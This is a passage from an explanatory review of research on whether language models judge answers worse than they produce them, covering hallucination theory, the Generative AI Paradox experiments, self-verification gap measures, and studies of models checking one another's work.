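Suppose a model writes a wrong birthday 2 per cent of the time and δ is 0.01. Its classifier is then wrong on at most 1.6 per cent of the test, even though its training included no labelled errors. A well-calibrated model that writes well must also be good at this kind of judging, provided there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For judgments of this kind, that contradicts the strong conclusion that models judge worse than they produce. But the classifier relies on likelihood scores, so the result doesn't extend to verdicts the model gives when asked.

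The test also uses random errors, which are easier to catch than the ones a model makes. Suppose a model gives a person's correct birthday a probability of 0.98 and 1 January a probability of 0.02. Both are above the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier accepts them. It accepts only one of the 364 wrong dates, so its error rate on the whole test is just 0.14 per cent. But 1 January is the only mistake the model ever writes, and the classifier accepts it every time. When someone uses a model to check its own work, the errors to be caught are the ones the model makes.

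The inequality gives no useful bound for true-or-false questions, because with one right answer and one wrong one, |V|/|E| is 1 and the right-hand side can't rise above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions, which they apply to an old kind of model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", the model's prediction is the same whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so it can't classify "her mind" and "his mind" correctly. Averaged over the two sentences, it must write the wrong one at least half the time.

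### Why the results don't conflict

Karbasi and colleagues count a model as hallucinating whether it makes one error in a million outputs or nothing but errors. Kalai and colleagues weigh errors by how often they occur, so a detector could do very well on their test and still lose Karbasi and colleagues' detection game because of a few rare strings. Kalai and colleagues also draw their errors uniformly at random, which is possible only with a finite set of strings.

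The adversary's control over the order of the examples matters less. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) showed in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that if no learner can identify the languages in a collection from examples listed by an adversary, none can do so from random samples either. The adversary still chooses the language and the distribution the samples are drawn from.

The more important difference is how much the model has to produce. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm has to produce only some valid strings, whereas Kalai and colleagues consider a model that roughly matches the whole distribution. To study the step from one to the other, Kalavasis and colleagues asked whether a generator could eventually output every unseen string in K and nothing outside it. They proved that this is impossible for next-token generators on any collection whose languages a learner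 can't identify.

The proof uses the generator as a judge. A next-token generator could write a given string if, when run along that string, it gives every token a probability above zero. If the generator could write exactly the strings in K, this check would decide whether any string belonged to K, and a learner could use it to rule out the candidates that are too large. A generator that covered the whole language without errors would therefore contain a perfect error detector, which is why correct examples alone can't produce such a generator in the hard collections.

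The check wouldn't work on a real language model, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Under pure sampling, it could write any string. Kalai and colleagues' threshold is a practical version of the same idea, using 1/|E| instead of zero.

Their δ also accounts for models that cover only a small part of the language. A model that always writes the same valid sentence has an err of 0, but its classifier rejects nearly every other valid sentence. The inequality still holds because the model gives that sentence all its probability and the corpus gives it almost none, which makes δ close to 1. The pretraining loss heavily penalises such a model, so a pretrained model is much closer to Kalai and colleagues' case, where δ is small, than to a model that repeats one sentence.

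Recent work has brought the theory of generation closer to practice by counting how often errors occur. In *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) let a generator keep making errors for ever, provided they become increasingly rare. If it makes one at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it has made ten by step 1,024, just under 1 per cent, and only twenty by step 1,048,576. They found that allowing such errors can greatly increase how much of the language a generator covers when the adversary withholds most of it. If the adversary reveals almost nothing, their algorithm's guaranteed coverage approaches 100 per cent, while the best known guarantee for generators that must eventually stop making errors approaches zero.

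Panigrahi and colleagues found collections, too large to put on a numbered list, for which a generator can reduce its long-run error rate to a given level but no lower. Both of these papers relax the demands on the generator but not on the detector. Karbasi and colleagues had suggested relaxing the detector's task too, so that it only has to report whether hallucinations exceed some share of the output. They left open whether that is easier.

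### Which assumptions fit real corpora?

Gold, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and Karbasi and colleagues all assume that every example is correct and that every correct string eventually appears. Neither assumption holds for the web. In *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) found that an algorithm can still generate from every countable collection of languages if the share of bad examples shrinks towards zero, even if many correct strings never appear. If the share stays constant, as one would expect on the web, the guarantee fails for some collections. If the generator must also cover a substantial part of the language, infinitely many bad examples make it fail for some collections, however rare those examples are.

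Language models write coherent text even when trained on such data. This suggests that real languages have regularities that worst-case collections of languages lack, and these regularities might also make errors easier to detect than Karbasi and colleagues' theorem implies. Mehrotra and colleagues offer some support for this. They show that a generator can cover a substantial part of the language despite infinitely many errors, as long as the share of errors shrinks to zero and the adversary has to present simpler examples roughly before harder ones.

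Omissions are a more serious problem for a judge. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) points out that if the examples come only from some part of K, no algorithm can tell K from another candidate that contains that part. A sentence may be missing from a corpus because it is false or because nobody has written it down, and correct examples alone don't show which. For an obscure person's birthday, the correct date and the 364 wrong ones may all be missing.

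Pretraining data also contains some labelled errors, which the impossibility theorem assumes the learner doesn't see. Karbasi and colleagues treat pretraining as learning from positive examples alone, which is accurate if K is the set of texts that people write, but not if K is the set of true statements. For example, a page that reads "Many people think the capital of Australia is Sydney, but it isn't" is a positive example of text that people write, and it contains a false statement labelled as false. So the theorem doesn't rule out that a base model could learn to recognise false statements.

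These labels are patchy, though, and some are wrong. Others were right when written but are wrong now, and models can keep affirming outdated facts. Li and colleagues show that in the worst case, an adversary can make any two candidates fit the same data if the number of false pairs keeps growing without limit, even extremely slowly.

Corrections are also unevenly spread, being common for code and proofs but rare for facts such as a private person's birthday. If a learner needs labelled errors, a base model should judge best on the subjects where people most often correct each other in writing.

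## What is the generative AI paradox, and what did its first tests show?

The generative AI paradox is the hypothesis that a generative model understands its own type of output less well than a person who can produce output of the same quality. West and colleagues proposed it in October 2023 and presented a revised version in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Someone who can write a good summary of a news article can nearly always tell a good summary from a bad one. West and colleagues suspected that a model can be good at producing output without being equally good at judging it, so they compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several image models with people.

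### A comparison with people

*The Generative AI Paradox* describes models' generative abilities as "not contingent upon" their understanding, and therefore able to exceed it. For a task t, the hypothesis is

g(human, t) = g(m_g, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(m_u, t) > ε

Here g measures generation and u measures understanding. The model m_g generates and m_u is tested on understanding, and they may be the same model. If a person and a model generate equally well, the person should understand better by more than the margin ε, which is meant to be "reasonably large" but has no fixed value.

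The formula compares a model's judging with that of people who write equally well, not with the model's own writing. Suppose a model writes acceptable answers to 80 per cent of questions and picks the right answer from a list 85 per cent of the time. If people who write equally well pick the right answer 97 per cent of the time, the hypothesis holds for any ε below 12 points, even though the model scores higher at judging than at writing. If those people also scored 85 per cent, the hypothesis would fail. So evidence for the paradox isn't necessarily evidence for the strong conclusion that models judge worse than they produce.

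In one test, West and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write text that met exact constraints, such as a ten-word sentence whose third word is "soft", seventh is "beach" and tenth is "math". They then asked it whether its own text met the constraint, and it was often better at checking than at writing. They consider such checks trivial for people, so GPT-4 could still fall short of a human standard at checking.

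### Choosing the right answer

In selective evaluation, a model first answers a question freely and then chooses the right answer from a list. West and colleagues did this with 13 language datasets covering common sense, dialogue, reading comprehension, summarisation and inference. In one example, the model had to explain why Austin went to a bar and had a drink after a rough day at work. GPT-4 sensibly wrote that Austin probably wanted to relax. But when given a list, it chose "Go to the bar" over "Settle down", which counted as an error.

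A free-form answer counted as acceptable if most of three crowdworkers judged it so. A multiple-choice answer counted as correct only if it matched the dataset's answer key. For the human generation score, workers rated the datasets' own reference answers. For the human multiple-choice score, three workers answered each question and their majority vote was the human answer.

The prediction was that models would match or beat people at generating but fall behind them at choosing. At least one of the two models did so on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both did on 7. The prediction leaves out the margin ε, so even a small lag fits it. With 500 examples per task, an accuracy of 90 per cent has a sampling error of about 2.6 points either way, so the smallest gaps could be noise.

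Workers also compared the models' answers with the human reference answers and often preferred GPT-4's, usually because its answers were longer, more elegant and more informative. Those who preferred the human answers tended to like their brevity.

### Who the humans were

A direct test of the formula would require people who generate as well as the model, and West and colleagues didn't recruit any. They used the reference answers already in each dataset, and a pool of 130 crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying round made the choices. On the summarisation dataset, XSUM, a BBC journalist wrote the human summary and a group of crowdworkers did the choosing. West and colleagues assume, plausibly but without measuring it, that people who could write as well as GPT-4 would choose even better than the crowdworkers did.

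The reference answers were also a weak standard for judging writing. Eleven of the thirteen datasets were designed as multiple-choice, so a reference answer could be a phrase like "Settle down", which its writer never meant as a full reply. A reader may well prefer GPT-4's complete sentence, but that is weak evidence that GPT-4 writes better than a person who is trying to write well.

Both people and GPT-4 were marked more leniently on free answers than on choices. Many different explanations of Austin's evening would satisfy a crowdworker, but only one option matched the key. People had an advantage over GPT-4 in choosing, however. If each worker is right 85 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three will be right 94 per cent of the time. GPT-4 gave a single answer, sampled at a temperature of 1. If it assigned the right option a probability of 0.7 on every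 question, it would score about 70 per cent this way, but 100 per cent if it always took its most probable option.

These features probably widened the gap between models and people, but a gap may have existed without them, and they can't explain the lowest score in the study.

### From 100 per cent to 19

West and colleagues had to make their own wrong options for XSUM and for FaithDial, a dataset of conversations based on a source text. The easy ones were correct answers to other items, so they were usually off topic. To make the hard ones, they replaced up to two names or other entities in the source text with others of the same type from the same document, then had GPT-4 write a response to the altered text. These options were fluent and on topic but wrong in a detail.

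Each XSUM question had one right option and three wrong ones. GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the wrong options were easy to rule out, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were hard, while people's accuracy stayed high. Guessing would score 25 per cent on average, and over 500 questions a guesser would score 19 per cent or less only about one time in a thousand. So GPT-4 probably wasn't just unable to tell the options apart, and something seems to have led it to the wrong ones.

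Part of the reason may be that GPT-4 wrote the wrong options and a journalist wrote the right one. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of summaries of the same news article, drawn from 1,000 XSUM articles and 1,000 from another dataset. Each model tended to prefer its own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was human-written. A model with this preference could score below chance on West and colleagues' test even if it noticed some of the altered details.

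But a preference for its own text can't be the whole explanation, because West and colleagues saw the same downward trend in GPT-3.5, which hadn't written the options. A general preference for model-written text could explain the trend in both models, but the evidence for such a preference is mixed. When Panickssery and colleagues had models rate summaries one at a time, the models usually gave the human-written ones lower scores, except for GPT-3.5 on XSUM.

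The right answers on XSUM were also flawed. Each reference summary is the opening sentence of a BBC article, and the model sees only the rest of the article. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three annotators check 500 of these summaries against the articles. In 76.9 per cent of them, all three marked at least one word as unsupported. For example, the reference summary for an article about the London mayoral race gives the year as 2016, which the article never mentions. Most such additions are presumably true, since journalists wrote them, but a model that checked every detail against the article would often find fault with the right option as well as the wrong ones.

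GPT-4 did much better on FaithDial, where the right response is supposed to contain only what the source supports. It had written the hard wrong options for both datasets, so the difference suggests that the XSUM references were part of the problem. West and colleagues offer another explanation, that models make most mistakes when the material is long and difficult.

People's high scores show that the XSUM questions could be answered. However, people might have found some of the answers by style, because a journalist wrote the right option and GPT-4 wrote the other three. If GPT-4 had also written the right option, from the unaltered article, neither people nor models could have used authorship as a clue. Without such a control, GPT-4's 19 per cent shows that it was a bad judge on this test, but not how much of its failure came from not understanding the summaries.

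### Questions about a model's own text

In interrogative evaluation, the model answers questions about something it has just written. For XSUM, West and colleagues gave the model a reference summary, had it write an article to fit, and then asked it to choose the best summary of that article from the same candidates as before. For a dialogue dataset, the model wrote the conversation leading up to a given line and then picked the line that should follow.

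The researchers kept only the texts that workers had judged correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still made frequent errors when answering questions about the models' texts, and people consistently did better on the same questions. In the reversed XSUM task, the model wrote the article to fit the summary, so the right option should no longer contain unsupported facts, which was one of the earlier problems.

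The prediction for this test was about how well people understand their own writing. West and colleagues didn't measure this but assumed that people understand it almost perfectly. The assumption seems safe for simple questions about a text that the writer can reread, but less safe for questions about whether the text is correct, because writers often overlook their own mistakes.

The best-known examples come from a small set of stories. GPT-4 wrote about three friends who build a house after "years of saving money and sketching designs", and then answered that the story mentioned only one design. In another story, three friends find treasure and report it to the town authorities. GPT-4 answered that a reader would expect the friends to inform the authorities, but it also chose their decision to do so as the most surprising part of the story.

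West and colleagues selected simple questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so these examples don't show how often it failed. Some of the marking is also debatable. The house story mentions the plumbing after the walls and roof, and GPT-4 answered that the plumbing came later. West and colleagues marked this wrong because plumbing usually goes in before the walls are finished.

### Images drawn by one model and judged by another

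West and colleagues tested image generation with Midjourney and image understanding with CLIP and OpenCLIP, which score how well an image fits a caption. Midjourney generated four images for each caption, using captions from four datasets, and succeeded if at least one image matched. CLIP and OpenCLIP had to choose the better of two images for a caption. The wrong image was either an easy one from a different caption or a hard one, which was a failed attempt at the same caption with a subtle mistake.

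| Source of captions | Midjourney success | OpenCLIP, easy pairs | OpenCLIP, hard pairs | People, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85% | 100% | 63% | 86% |
| PaintSkill | 80% | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| T2ICompBench | 71% | 100% | 69% | 94% |
| DrawBench | 63% | 100% | 69% | 100% |

OpenCLIP scored about 69 per cent on hard pairs, which is much closer to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two images than to a perfect score. The sets were small, with 42 to 100 hard pairs for each source. West and colleagues didn't ask people to draw anything. They assumed that an average person couldn't match Midjourney's style, which is surely true, but Midjourney's success rate measures whether an image fits its caption. Many people could draw an image that does, such as a recognisable sheep to the left of a lamp.

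In the interrogative test, models answered 1,871 questions about Midjourney's images. People were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the source of the captions. The best version of BLIP-2, a model built to answer questions about images, scored 85 to 91 per cent, and Google's chatbot Bard scored 56 to 74 per cent. One model answered that a picture Midjourney had drawn for "a blue-colored pizza" was not a pizza.

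Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, object that using separate models makes the relationship between generating and judging hard to assess. West and colleagues had addressed this point in the ICLR version. The formula first referred to a single "model", but the revised one has m_g and m_u, with a note that they may differ. They also explain that image generators understand images less well than specialised models do, so using specialised models as judges gave AI its best chance of matching people.

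That answers the objection as it applies to the formula. But the paper's subtitle, "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand", is about a single model, and the image tests used different models for creating and understanding. The results are also weak evidence about the effect of generative training. CLIP fell short of people even though it learned by matching images to captions, which is much closer to training in judgment than to training in production.

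### Image models that do both

Jeong and colleagues tested generation and judgment in the same network, using three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In training, such a model receives an image with noise added to it, together with a caption, and learns to predict the noise. To use it as a judge, a researcher adds noise to a finished image, has the model predict that noise under each candidate caption, and picks the caption c with the smallest average error:

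error(c) = average over t and n of w(t) × ‖n − n̂(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here n is the added noise, n̂ is the model's prediction of that noise, z_t is the noisy image, t is the noise level, and w(t) is the weight given to that level. The error is a proxy for the probability of the image given the caption, so this method uses a likelihood score and never prompts the model to state a judgment.

Each model generated images for captions such as "a parking meter left of a teddy bear". Three people removed the incorrect images, and the model then had to choose the right caption for each remaining image over alternatives such as "right of" and "above". The better a model was at generating a type of scene, the better it was at choosing the captions, with a correlation of 0.77. Some of the scores depend on very few images, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced only six correct images out of 400 for captions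 about position.

The link between drawing and judging was much weaker on images that a model hadn't drawn itself. The newest model, Stable Diffusion 3-m, was the best at drawing, but its accuracy fell by up to 40 points on some tasks when it judged images from the other two models. On existing tests, made up largely of real photographs and other images that the models hadn't drawn, it averaged 39 per cent, against 43 for the earlier versions. Jeong and colleagues then adjusted the weights w(t) using 5 per cent of the target data, without retraining the network, and the newest model became the best of the three. Its accuracy on one test rose from 63 to 98 per cent. As Dinh and Niehues found with translation, the network contained information that the usual scoring method didn't extract.

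Other models can both draw images and answer questions about them in words, so researchers can ask them to judge their own pictures. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement*, had six such models draw pictures and then say whether each one matched its prompt. One model rejected 58 per cent of its own pictures. A stronger model checked the rejections and agreed with more than half of each model's, and in some cases all of them. So most of the rejections came from bad drawing rather than bad judging. The check covered only rejected pictures, so it doesn't show how many bad ones the models accepted.

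For *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 646 questions that a model can answer in either words or pictures. In one type, the model sees three ducks and two birds and has to swap the numbers, either by writing "two ducks and three birds" or by drawing them. Most models did better in words. The open model Bagel answered 88 per cent of questions about world knowledge correctly in words and 59 per cent in pictures, although it did better in pictures when following editing instructions. These results are only indirect evidence about evaluation, because answering in words isn't the same as judging a picture.

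Wang and colleagues' training experiment is more relevant to the idea that generation doesn't depend on understanding. They taught models false associations, such as calling a banana an apple. Models that learned an association by describing pictures showed almost no sign of it when drawing. Learning by drawing also had little effect on descriptions, so learning to produce something didn't teach these models to recognise it.

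The design of the networks may explain this better than their training objective. *What Generation Knows* (2026) notes that newer models of this kind increasingly use separate pathways to understand and generate images, and that learning to generate still gives limited help with understanding.

None of these three experiments compares the models with people who draw equally well, so they don't test the formula. They do show that image models don't always judge worse than they draw. In Han and colleagues' tests, models often judged images better than they drew them. Results for stronger models are mixed. *Have we unified image generation and understanding yet?* (2025) found that GPT-4o drew high-quality images but often failed to reason properly about what it had generated.

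### Four proposed causes

West and colleagues suggest several causes for the gap and leave others to test them. Two of these causes, the training objective and the mixture of many authors in the training text, also appear in the argument about next-token prediction.

Another possible explanation is the breadth of a model's training data. "The Generative AI Paradox" estimates that an average reader would need more than 32 years just to read Wikipedia. Models are trained on far more text than that, so their data may already include the solution to a problem that a person would have to work out. If this is the cause, the gap should be largest on well-known material and smaller on problems that are new to both models and people.

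The last possible explanation is economic pressure. People find it hard to write and draw well, so a machine that can do so is valuable, and developers may have favoured designs and training methods that improve generation. In that case, the gap should narrow once developers put similar effort into models that check work. If the pretraining objective is responsible instead, the gap should persist unless later training removes it.

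The experiments can't separate these causes, because they don't vary the objective, the data or the developers' incentives. Both language models had also been through post-training, so their scores don't show what pretraining alone had taught them.

### The missing repeat

West and colleagues tested their language models between July and September 2023, so the scores are out of date. They expected the paradox to be stronger in weaker models, as they had often seen when comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. If that pattern continued, later models should have narrowed the gap with humans. But nobody seems to have published a repeat of the human comparison with models from 2025 or 2026.

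Later research has mostly tested models without comparing them with people. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (2024), for example, compares how well models answer trivia questions with how well they evaluate answers to them. Other work, from 2025, studies "potemkins", cases in which a model appears to know a concept but fails to apply it. In a LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, one writer regrets that the potemkin research has no human baseline and guesses, without measurements, that people would fail less often than the 20 to 30 per cent found for models.

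A proper replication would have the same people write answers and choose between them, and would compare each model with the people whose writing scored about as well as its own. The right and wrong options would need to come from the same mix of human and model authors. Some models now write better than almost everyone on some tasks, so there may be few people to compare them with, and the formula makes no prediction when nobody writes as well as the model.

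## Are language models worse at judging answers than at producing them?

Language models are sometimes worse at judging answers than at producing them, but not as a rule. When researchers test the same model on both tasks, it tends to judge better than it produces when answers are easier to check than to find, as with a Sudoku grid or a half-remembered basketball score, and the model is able to carry out the check. This advantage shrinks or disappears when checking an answer requires solving the problem again. Models are worst at judging the mistakes of capable models, including their own. Some of the cases where models judge worse than they produce matter to people who want models to check each other's work.

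Testing the strong conclusion takes no comparison with people, only one model, one set of questions and two scores.

### Why the two scores are hard to compare

*The Future of Facts* reports a test of GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's flagship models in the spring of 2026, on the final scores of NBA games from around 2013. The model gave the right score half the time when asked for one. When asked whether a proposed score was right, it accepted 80 per cent of the correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of the false ones, for an average of 84 per cent.

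Random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the open ones, so the gap between 84 and 50 per cent overstates the model's advantage at judging. One way to correct for this is to estimate how many yes-or-no answers the model knew, assuming it guessed the rest. If it knew 68 per cent and guessed the other 32, getting half of those right, it would score 84. The model therefore still does better at judging, by 68 per cent to 50.

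How useful a verdict is also depends on how often the proposed answers are wrong. If nine in ten of the scores people ask about are correct, GPT-5.4's verdicts would be right 81 per cent of the time, while always replying "correct" would be right 90 per cent of the time. The verdicts are much more useful if two friends disagree about a score and one of them is right. The model would accept only the right score 70 per cent of the time, only the wrong one 2 per cent of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

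Some wrong answers are also harder to spot than others, as GPT-4's fall from 100 to 19 per cent on news summaries showed. Newer models have a milder form of the same weakness. *The Future of Facts* asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a given song had held a given place in the Billboard chart in a given week. They were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that place a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. A researcher can therefore raise or lower a model's judging score by choosing easier or harder wrong answers, without changing its production score.

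### Marking other models' trivia answers

One remedy is to use wrong answers that models really gave. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* describes such a test on 905 questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA. In December 2023 the researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM-2 and the smaller open model Vicuna-13b answer the questions. They marked the answers by hand, then had the first three models judge the others' answers without seeing the official ones.

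| Model | Own answers right | Verdicts right | Score for accepting everything (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% | 64% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% | 71% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged answers less accurately than they produced them, as the strong conclusion predicts. PaLM-2 judged more accurately than it answered, but only because it accepted nearly every answer. On questions each model had answered correctly itself, PaLM-2 rejected only 51 of the other models' 313 wrong answers, while GPT-4 rejected 460 of 578.

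GPT-4's deficit in judging came entirely from Vicuna's answers, which often ran on into new questions. It judged 64 per cent of those answers correctly. For GPT-3.5's and PaLM-2's answers, it was right 88 and 87 per cent of the time, about the same as its own score on the quiz.

The judges also accepted many correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves: 118 of 161 for GPT-3.5, 35 of 45 for GPT-4 and 296 of 332 for PaLM-2. The researchers call these verdicts unfaithful because they don't match the knowledge the judge seemed to show in its own answers. A more ordinary explanation for GPT-4's verdicts is that recognising a name is easier than recalling it. GPT-4 accepted 78 per cent of these correct answers but only 20 per cent of the wrong answers to questions it had got right, so it wasn't simply agreeing with everything. However, it may accept more wrong answers on questions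 it gets wrong itself, and 45 cases is a small sample. PaLM-2 accepted 89 per cent of the correct answers and 84 per cent of the wrong ones, so its correct verdicts are very weak evidence that it could tell the two apart.

### Choosing among a model's own answers

Jiang and colleagues had each model sample several answers to a question and then pick the best of them. They defined

DG-DIFF = S_disc − S_gen

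S_gen is the average score of an answer drawn at random from the model's own samples, and S_disc is the average score of the answer the model picks. A model that picks at random has a DG-DIFF of zero, so the measure accounts for chance.

The researchers tested 14 models on four tasks: TriviaQA, GSM8K (school maths problems), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MT-Bench (instructions, with GPT-4 grading the responses out of 10). The average DG-DIFF was −0.76 points on GSM8K, −0.99 on TriviaQA and 0.06 on TruthfulQA, all out of 100, and −0.06 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale.

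Both extremes came from Meta's LLaMA-2 models on TriviaQA. (The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the weights that training adjusts.) LLaMA-2 70B scored 53.2 with a random answer and 56.4 with the one it chose, while LLaMA-2 7B fell from 37.1 to 20.2. Without the 7B result, the TriviaQA average would be about +0.2. A fall so far below random choice needs a special cause. The scoring may have contributed, because Jiang and colleagues gave a model the score of its worst answer if its reply didn't name one of the options.

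Their claim was that models are not reliably better at picking than at producing, so that DG-DIFF is zero or less. They made this the null hypothesis, which a statistical test keeps unless the data count strongly against it. They report that they could not reject it in 54 of 56 experiments, and they took this as support. (Their results table has 55 entries, because they didn't test GPT-4-turbo on MT-Bench.)

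Failing to reject a hypothesis is evidence for it only if the test would probably have rejected it if it were false, and tests often miss effects this small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. Suppose that on 132 of them, either the model's pick or the random answer is right, but not both. To reach significance, the model's picks would have to be right on about 19 more questions than the random answers, a difference of 1.4 percentage points. If the model's judging really added one point, the result would still fall short of significance about 70 per cent of the time.

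The strongest models were usually slightly better at judging answers than at producing them. LLaMA-3 70B, its instruction-tuned version, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had a positive DG-DIFF in 14 of their 15 experiments combined, though it was never more than 2.1 points.

Small differences are unsurprising, because a model's choice among its sampled answers affects its score only when those answers differ in quality. Suppose a model answers 100 questions four times each. All four answers are right on 70 questions and all four are wrong on 20. On the remaining 10, two answers are right and two are wrong. Picking at random would score 70 + 5 = 75 on average. A model that picks a right answer on 8 of the 10 mixed questions scores 78, so its DG-DIFF is 3. A perfect judge would have a DG-DIFF of only 5. With two mixed questions instead of ten, the same 80 per cent success rate would give a DG-DIFF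 of 0.6.

On the other 90 questions, the judge's skill makes no difference. Even if it correctly judged every answer to the 20 failed questions to be wrong, it would get no credit. So a DG-DIFF near zero means that letting the model pick gained little over taking one of its answers at random. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that models can improve by reviewing their own work, which was Jiang and colleagues' main interest, but it doesn't show that a model judges worse than it produces.

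They also made the wrong answers easier to spot, by replacing them with correct answers to other questions on TriviaQA and by multiplying or dividing them by 100 on GSM8K. The models then picked the right answer more often on both tasks, and on TriviaQA they picked it much more often than they produced it. Evidently they could follow the instructions and pick out a right answer, but struggled to tell it from their own plausible mistakes. Two Flan models, which have a different pretraining objective, also had a larger DG-DIFF on some tasks.

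### Filtering a large number of answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, found clearer gains from self-checking. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the same model judge every answer, and discarded the ones it marked down. Their generation-verification gap is

gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose 64 of the 128 answers are right, and the model keeps 48 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 50 to 75 per cent, so the gap is 25 points. The relative gap divides this by the 50 points of possible improvement, which gives 50 per cent. Song and colleagues calculate the relative gap for each question and average the results. Like DG-DIFF, both measures are zero on any question where the answers are all right or all wrong.

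The experiments used only base models and got judgments in several ways. One method scored an answer by the probability the model gave to "Correct" as opposed to "Incorrect". In others, the model wrote a short justification followed by a verdict or a mark out of 10, or compared answers in a knockout tournament.

On GSM8K, the smallest Qwen-1.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) had a gap of zero or less under most of these methods. Song and colleagues say the same of Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, although both models have mostly small positive gaps in their detailed results. Larger models usually gained a few points.

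When the models gave marks out of 10, the relative gap grew with size. In the Qwen-1.5 family it was −0.1 per cent for the 0.5B model, 5.5 per cent for the 7B and 15.0 per cent for the 72B. Song and colleagues suggest that the gap rises by about the same amount with each doubling of pretraining compute, the total calculation used in pretraining. But the pattern depends on the scoring method. When the score was the probability of "Correct", the relative gap was −15.5 per cent for the 14B model and 18.7 per cent for the 72B.

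The plain gap shows no such trend. With marks out of 10, it was 1.8 points for the 7B model and 2.5 for the 72B. Some of the growth in the relative gap is just arithmetic. A gain of two points removes 4 per cent of the errors if a model is right half the time, but 20 per cent if it is right 90 per cent of the time. Still, a strong model's remaining errors are probably harder to catch, so it has to judge better to gain the same two points.

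For large models, the two studies' measurements differ less than their conclusions. On GSM8K, Jiang and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 70B gained 2.2 points by picking among its answers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Song and colleagues found gains of 3.4 to 5.7 points for the same model, depending on the method. The results for LLaMA-3 8B do conflict. It lost 3.6 points in Jiang and colleagues' study but mostly gained in Song and colleagues' study, by up to 5.3 points.

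### Facts and Sudoku

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41 per cent of them correctly, and filtering changed that by less than a third of a percentage point. They reason that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

GPT-5.4's verdicts on basketball scores seem to contradict this. The results probably differ because the researchers supplied the right answer in the basketball test, so a model that could recognise the score but not recall it did well. In Song and colleagues' test, the model had to produce the right answer before it could recognise it, so filtering couldn't help if it gave the same wrong answer all 128 times.

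Whether models are better at judging answers than at producing them also depends on how much text about a fact was in their training data. *The Future of Facts* compared stock market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Models could neither state nor check a fact when there was very little text about the event, and could do both when there was plenty. They were better at judging only when the amount of text was between these extremes, so an average over a mixed set of questions can hide the difference.

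Checking a Sudoku is much easier than solving it. To check a four-by-four grid, a model only has to confirm that each row, column and two-by-two block contains the numbers 1 to 4. Song and colleagues expected large gaps, but found them in only a few of the largest models. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles, and filtering raised this by 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models and Llama-3 70B gained nothing.

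A task can be easy to check in principle but too hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues suspect, after seeing the results, that pretraining text contains many checked maths problems but few checked Sudoku grids. If so, this would be another case where models are best at judging what people often judge in writing.

### Models that check while they answer

Newer models complicate the comparison because many check their work before they finish an answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. They pooled the questions, so a judge also gets credit for rejecting every answer to a question that the solver always gets wrong. DG-DIFF ignores such rejections.

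The strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Song and colleagues had found that self-checking improved with scale, but they tested older models. Lu and colleagues also saw larger gains in the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. To explain the difference, Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", which appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, but only 1 to 2 per cent of the older families'.

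A model can write "wait" without checking anything. But if Lu and colleagues are right, a reasoning model's production score already reflects much of its judging, so asking it for a further verdict would add little. A small gain from self-checking would then be weak evidence that the model judges badly.

The same models were more useful for judging answers from other model families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. A developer who wants a second model to check the first one's answers should therefore avoid using a closely related model.

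Gains were largest on school and competition maths, Sudoku and a logic puzzle whose solution must satisfy a list of conditions. They were smaller on commonsense, social science and natural science questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Matrix multiplication also lacks a shortcut for checking, since the obvious way to check a product is to multiply again.

### When judging means solving again

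In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and 14 open models judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. They mainly measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers a judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

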